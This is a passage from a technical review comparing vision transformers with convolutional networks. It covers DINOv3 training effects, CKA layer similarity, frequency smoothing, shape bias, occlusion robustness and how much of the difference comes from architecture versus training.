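| Model | VOC 2012 segmentation | DAVIS video tracking | Change in matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 53.1% / 56.0% | 60.1% / 59.3% | −11.8 points |
| ViT-Base | 65.6% / 67.9% | 61.8% / 55.5% | −16.9 points |
| ViT-Large | 71.9% / 79.6% | small gain | +3.3 points |

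Adding iBOT improved segmentation at every model size, but what got worse depended on the size. In the Small and Base models, appearance (a patch's colours and texture) remained about as easy to decode as before, while correspondence (finding the same patch in another view) became much worse. With iBOT, the Base model more often confused two overlapping dogs in a video. In the Large and Huge models, correspondence improved, but all six measures of appearance fell in the last block. Either one can thus get worse without the other doing so.

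Turning iBOT on also hides patches from the student in the whole-image loss, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the patch loss and the masking. The models are far smaller than DINOv3's 7B model and were trained on far less data.

Weng and colleagues then added Gram anchoring for the last 40 epochs, taking the initial Gram teacher from either the iBOT run itself or the run without iBOT. In ViT-Base, correct matches rose from 24.8% to 30.1% with the iBOT teacher and to 40.8% with the non-iBOT teacher, close to the roughly 42% of the model that never used iBOT. The DAVIS score rose from 55.5% to 57.6% and 61.4%, respectively, while appearance changed little.

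In ViT-Large, the teacher without iBOT made appearance easier to decode on all six measures but made matching worse. The models without iBOT had better correspondence at the smaller sizes, while at the larger sizes their appearance was easier to decode. Weng and colleagues suggest that Gram anchoring passes on whatever the teacher's similarities contain. Its loss compares patches only within a single view, so it does not directly require a patch to have the same token in another crop.

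## How the processing differs from that of convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, much of the spatial organisation is fixed before training starts. Each filter covers a small neighbourhood, usually 3 by 3 positions in a ResNet. The network applies the same filter everywhere, so when an object moves across the image, the response moves with it. The network also works in stages. A ResNet-50 first reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 56 by 56 positions. It then halves the sides of the grid at the start of each later stage until 7 by 7 positions remain, while the vector at each position gets longer. A standard ViT keeps the same grid and vector length from the first block to the last. Like a convolutional network, it applies the same weights at every position. But while a convolution uses the same weights to combine the same relative positions in every image, a ViT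 computes from each image how much each position draws on the others.

### Uniform layers and stages

Raghu and colleagues used CKA to compare all pairs of layers within ViTs and ResNets trained on JFT-300M, so a difference in training images can't explain what they found. In the ViTs, similarity was nearly uniform, and even early and late layers scored high against each other. The ResNet layers fell into clear stages, with much lower scores between early and late layers. (The phases within ViTs described earlier come from a different measure, the cosine similarity of single tokens.)

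A few early ViT layers resembled many ResNet layers. About 60 layers of a ResNet-50 resembled the lowest 25 or so of a ViT-B/32, and the lowest 100 layers of a ResNet-152 resembled about 30 of a ViT-H/14. These counts include normalisation layers and other intermediate outputs, so they are much higher than the numbers of blocks. The upper half of the ResNet resembled roughly the next third of the ViT. The last third of the ViT was less similar to every part of the ResNet, probably because these layers mainly work on the class token, which a ResNet doesn't have. Linear probes on the middle layers predicted ImageNet classes much better for the larger ViTs than for ResNets trained on the same data.

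The stages seem to come from the shrinking grid, not from convolution. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) found the same block pattern in the CKA scores of Swin and PiT, which use attention but reduce their grids in stages. When they removed single layers from trained networks, the loss of accuracy rose and fell once per stage in both ResNet and Swin. In the ResNet, removing a layer at the start of a stage did more damage than removing one at the end.

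*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) found a similar contrast with other measures. Neighbouring layers of ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, varied widely in how well they predicted each other. When the researchers trained probes on every layer, the accuracy for many individual classes changed unevenly from layer to layer in ConvNeXt but smoothly in ViTs. ConvNeXt has stages too, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of convolution from those of the changing grid.

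### What the skip connections carry

Both kinds of network have skip (or residual) connections, which form the residual stream. To compare the influence of these connections, Raghu and colleagues divided the length of the vector in the stream by the length of the update that each layer adds to it. The ratio was much higher in a ViT-B/16 than in a ResNet-50 throughout the network. The ViT's updates were therefore shorter relative to the vector in the stream, which keeps neighbouring layers similar.

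The uniform pattern depends on skip connections, since training ViTs without them in one block split the pattern in two. Accuracy fell by 4% when that block was in the middle of the network. The test covered only ViTs, so the claim that skip connections carry more in ViTs than in ResNets rests on the ratios.

A ResNet also interrupts its residual stream whenever the grid's resolution changes. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao et al., 2022) describes how, at the start of a stage, a learned stride-2 convolution replaces the shortcut that otherwise copies its input unchanged. This could explain why similarity drops at the stage boundaries.

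The final vectors of a ResNet are also less closely tied to their locations in the image than the patch tokens of a ViT with a class token. Each ResNet vector was about equally similar to input patches over a broad area. Part of this difference comes from the ResNet's use of average pooling, which also weakens the link to location in ViTs that use it.

### Attention smooths and convolution sharpens

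Because an attention head averages value vectors, it tends to weaken high frequencies, the rapid changes from one position to the next. For example, if a row of values alternates between 1 and −1, averaging with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 turns every value into 0. A convolution can have negative weights, and a filter of −1, 2 and −1 multiplies the same alternating values by four and turns a constant row into zeros.

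Park and Kim tested whether trained networks behave this way. They took the Fourier transform of each layer's output and subtracted the log amplitude at the lowest frequency from that at the highest. In a ResNet, the high frequencies tended to grow relative to the low ones, while in a ViT they tended to shrink. Within the ViT, the attention layers almost always reduced them and the MLPs increased them, though attention also increased them in the earliest part of the network. Attention also reduced the variance between positions, while convolutions and MLPs raised it. Park and Kim trained their networks from scratch with the same type of recipe, so differences in training are unlikely to explain these results.

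*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* argues on theoretical grounds that multiple heads, MLPs and skip connections can only slow the loss of high frequencies, because they amplify all frequencies equally. In Park and Kim's measurements, however, the MLPs raised high frequencies relative to low ones, so trained MLPs counter this loss more than the argument allows.

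The two kinds of network also respond differently to noise. Park and Kim restricted random noise $\boldsymbol\delta$ to a narrow band of frequencies with a mask $M_f$ and added it to the image:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{noise}} = \mathbf{x} + \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(\boldsymbol\delta)\odot M_f\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform. High-frequency noise hurt the ResNet, and low-frequency noise hurt the ViT. Ghiasi and colleagues similarly found that removing high frequencies from ImageNet photographs reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks more than that of ViTs. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), ViT-B did better than a ResNet on images containing only low frequencies and worse on images containing only high frequencies. Swin, Twins and ConViT, which add local or multi-scale processing to attention, did about as well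 as ViT-B on low frequencies and better on high ones. The weakness on fine detail therefore comes more from the plain ViT's design than from attention itself.

The smoothing can help even when it doesn't cover the whole image. Park and Kim trained ViTs on CIFAR-100 with attention restricted to windows. On an 8 by 8 grid of patches, 5 by 5 windows gave lower error than global attention on both training and test images. They conclude that attention helps because its weights adapt to the image, and that its long range makes training harder.

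Researchers have combined convolution and attention by replacing convolutional blocks of a ResNet-50 with local attention. Attention at the end of the second stage and in the last stage improved accuracy on CIFAR-100, but two or more attention blocks in the third stage reduced it. These experiments used tiny images, where information from distant parts of the image may matter less.

### Shape, texture and human errors

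Smoothing removes fine texture before it removes an object's overall shape, so it might make ViTs rely more on shape. The usual test uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Shape bias is the fraction of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. People mostly classify these images by shape, while ResNets trained on ImageNet mostly classify them by texture.

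Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, compared four ViTs with a ResNet-50 pretrained on the same images. The ViTs had a higher shape bias. The study also measured whether networks and people fail on the same images. Two observers with high accuracy agree often by chance, so the measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

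$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time should agree on 68% of images by chance. If they agree on 76%, $\kappa$ is 0.25.

By this measure, the ViTs were closer to people than the ResNet was. But $\kappa$ doesn't take into account which wrong answer an observer gives. When Tuli and colleagues compared all 240 ways of mistaking one of 16 categories for another, the ResNet was closer to people. Shape bias leaves out most of these errors because it counts only answers that match the shape or the texture. The comparison also included only one ResNet, which had less than a third as many parameters as the smallest ViT.

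Training can change shape bias without changing the architecture. Fine-tuning on rotated, blurred, recoloured and partly hidden images raised it in both the ResNet and a ViT, but the ResNet's errors became less like people's, while the ViT's didn't change significantly. Across four convolutional networks in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), agreement with human errors ($\kappa$) rose from 0.066 to 0.195 as shape bias rose from 20.5% to 81.4%. A higher shape bias often goes with more human-like errors but doesn't guarantee them. Raising it can also reduce accuracy. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, a DeiT-S trained on images with misleading textures had a shape bias of 93% but only 52.5% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

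Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the mixed images are a poor test. The added textures contain colours and pieces of outline, and they cover the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture signal. In the original human experiment, people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one type of information at a time, by cutting each image into a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces, smoothing its texture while keeping the edges, or removing its colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

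| Observer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

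Even the ResNet trained with the basic recipe kept about 80% of its accuracy without fine texture. It depended most on local shape, which the 6 by 6 shuffle destroys. A modern training recipe more than doubled its score on the shuffle test and brought it within two points of the ViT. A newer recipe doesn't always help, because other convolutional networks remained sensitive to the shuffle, with EfficientNet keeping only 24% of its accuracy. DeiT's lead of 11 points over the modern ResNet could reflect its architecture, but DeiT also has more than three times as many parameters. Burgert and colleagues also note that some training distortions resemble the test distortions, which could favour the models trained with them.

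ViTs encode shape separately from texture. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes on natural photographs to separate figure from background. For most models, the probes worked almost as well on images whose regions had been filled with random textures or colours. However, simple methods based on texture boundaries also did well on these altered images.

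### Hidden and shuffled patches

The largest reported difference between the two architectures is in how well they handle images with missing parts. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* blacked out random patches of ImageNet photographs. With half of the patches gone, DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly, while a ResNet-50 of similar size classified 0.1% correctly. With 90% gone, the larger DeiT-B still classified 37% correctly. The transformer's final features also changed less. With half the patches missing, the correlation between the features of the original and the damaged image was 0.77 for DeiT-B's class token and 0.13 for the ResNet.

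However, the models in this comparison were trained differently. DeiT was trained with distortions that erase rectangles from images or paste in rectangles from other images, and the ResNet-50 had no comparable training. In the same paper's tests on blur, noise, fog and other common damage, training a ResNet-50 with stronger distortions closed about half of the gap with DeiT-S. The average error, where lower is better, was 76.7 for the standard ResNet-50, 65.3 for the one trained with stronger distortions, and 54.6 for DeiT-S.

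The black squares also coincide with the ViT's patches, so every visible patch enters the network undamaged. Convolutional filters slide across the edges of the squares and mix black pixels with the image. The shuffling experiments suggest that this alignment helps. DeiT kept its accuracy better than convolutional networks when the researchers shuffled pieces of the image, but its accuracy peaked when the pieces matched its patches exactly. The modern ResNet came close to the ViT on Burgert and colleagues' 6 by 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide and do not line up with 16-pixel patches.

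### Separating architecture from training

Liu and colleagues tested how much of the difference in accuracy comes from attention by modifying a ResNet-50 step by step without adding attention. They first changed only the training, using a recipe close to those of DeiT and Swin, which raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, nearly half of the total gain. They then adopted design choices from transformers, such as separate layers for mixing positions and mixing the numbers within a vector, wider hidden layers, and fewer activation functions. Widening the filters from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 positions added 0.7 points, and still wider filters didn't help. The final network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for a Swin transformer of similar size.

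ConvNeXt and Swin both work in stages, so Liu and colleagues also built versions of ConvNeXt that keep the same grid size and vector length throughout, as a standard ViT does.

| Size | ViT | ConvNeXt without stages |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| Base | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| Large | 82.6% | 82.6% |

Liu and colleagues compared ViTs with convolutional networks that also keep a constant grid. At each size, the two have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, with similar numbers of parameters and similar computation, so attention is not necessary for this level of performance. Because these networks combine convolution with a constant grid, they would also be a good test of what makes ViT layers uniform, but Liu and colleagues did not compare the layers.

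The advantage that ViTs showed over ResNets on large datasets does not extend to all convolutional networks. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, on JFT-300M, ViTs needed between a quarter and half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same performance. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained NFNets, a newer convolutional design, on the larger JFT-4B, using up to 110,000 core-hours on specialised chips. After fine-tuning, the NFNets matched the published results of ViTs trained with comparable amounts of computation, and the best reached 90.4% on ImageNet.

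The lack of built-in assumptions holds ViTs back when training data is scarce. Park and Kim attribute this to difficulty with optimisation rather than overfitting. When they reduced the training set, a ViT's loss on the training images rose along with its test error, whereas an overfitted network would have a low training loss. Early in training, the ViT's loss surface curved downwards in many directions, while a ResNet's did so in only a few. More data reduced the number of these directions.

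The DINOv3 family allows a comparison beyond supervised training, because its ConvNeXts and smaller ViTs were trained to match the outputs of the same 7B transformer. The table compares networks of nearly equal size at a resolution of 512 pixels. The classification test uses ImageNet images with corrected labels, and the segmentation test uses a linear classifier on frozen features.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K overlap | Billion operations per image |
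|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | Labels | 87.8% | 26.5% | 81 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | DINOv3 teacher | 89.2% | 46.3% | 81 |
| ViT-Base | DINOv3 teacher | 89.3% | 51.8% | 216 |

Training the same ConvNeXt differently raised segmentation overlap by almost 20 points. Replacing it with a ViT added another 5.5 points but made almost no difference to classification. Those 5.5 points may not come from attention alone, because the ViT uses over two and a half times as much computation and its teacher is also a ViT. Training also made more difference than architecture in Adeli and colleagues' object-grouping tests, described earlier.

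### Convergence and the limits of CKA

Some differences disappear when the comparison covers many models trained on the same images. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested networks on objects drawn only as separate dots or short line segments. Among models trained on ImageNet alone, convolutional networks averaged 32.49% correct and ViTs 31.24%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accuracy also changed similarly in both groups as the number of dots or segments increased.

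Similar performance does not show that two networks compute their answers in the same way. ConvNeXt matches ViTs in accuracy, but its layers still change less smoothly. To find out whether strong models of both kinds converge internally, researchers have to compare their representations directly, and CKA is not well suited to this. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), two networks can contain exactly corresponding features and still get a low CKA score if one scales some features differently or holds more copies of them. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance, and a second layer has the same features but with 100 copies of the first one. The CKA between them is

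$$\frac{100+99}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{100^2+99}} \approx 0.20$$

although both layers hold the same information. The low similarity between a ViT's last layers and a ResNet could therefore reflect a different weighting of shared features as well as different features. A high score has limits too, since it describes only the images in the test and need not hold for others.

Sampling can raise the score, as noted earlier for the standard estimator, but it can also lower it. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that a popular corrected estimator can fall arbitrarily low, even for perfectly aligned representations, when researchers record only some of the inputs and neurons. Raghu and colleagues approximated this estimator, but the problem is less serious for their networks than for brain recordings because they could record every unit.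 Their scores also barely changed when they used smaller batches or fewer images. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the contrast between uniform ViT layers and staged ResNet layers, but it remains unclear how much the low scores between the two architectures reflect different features.
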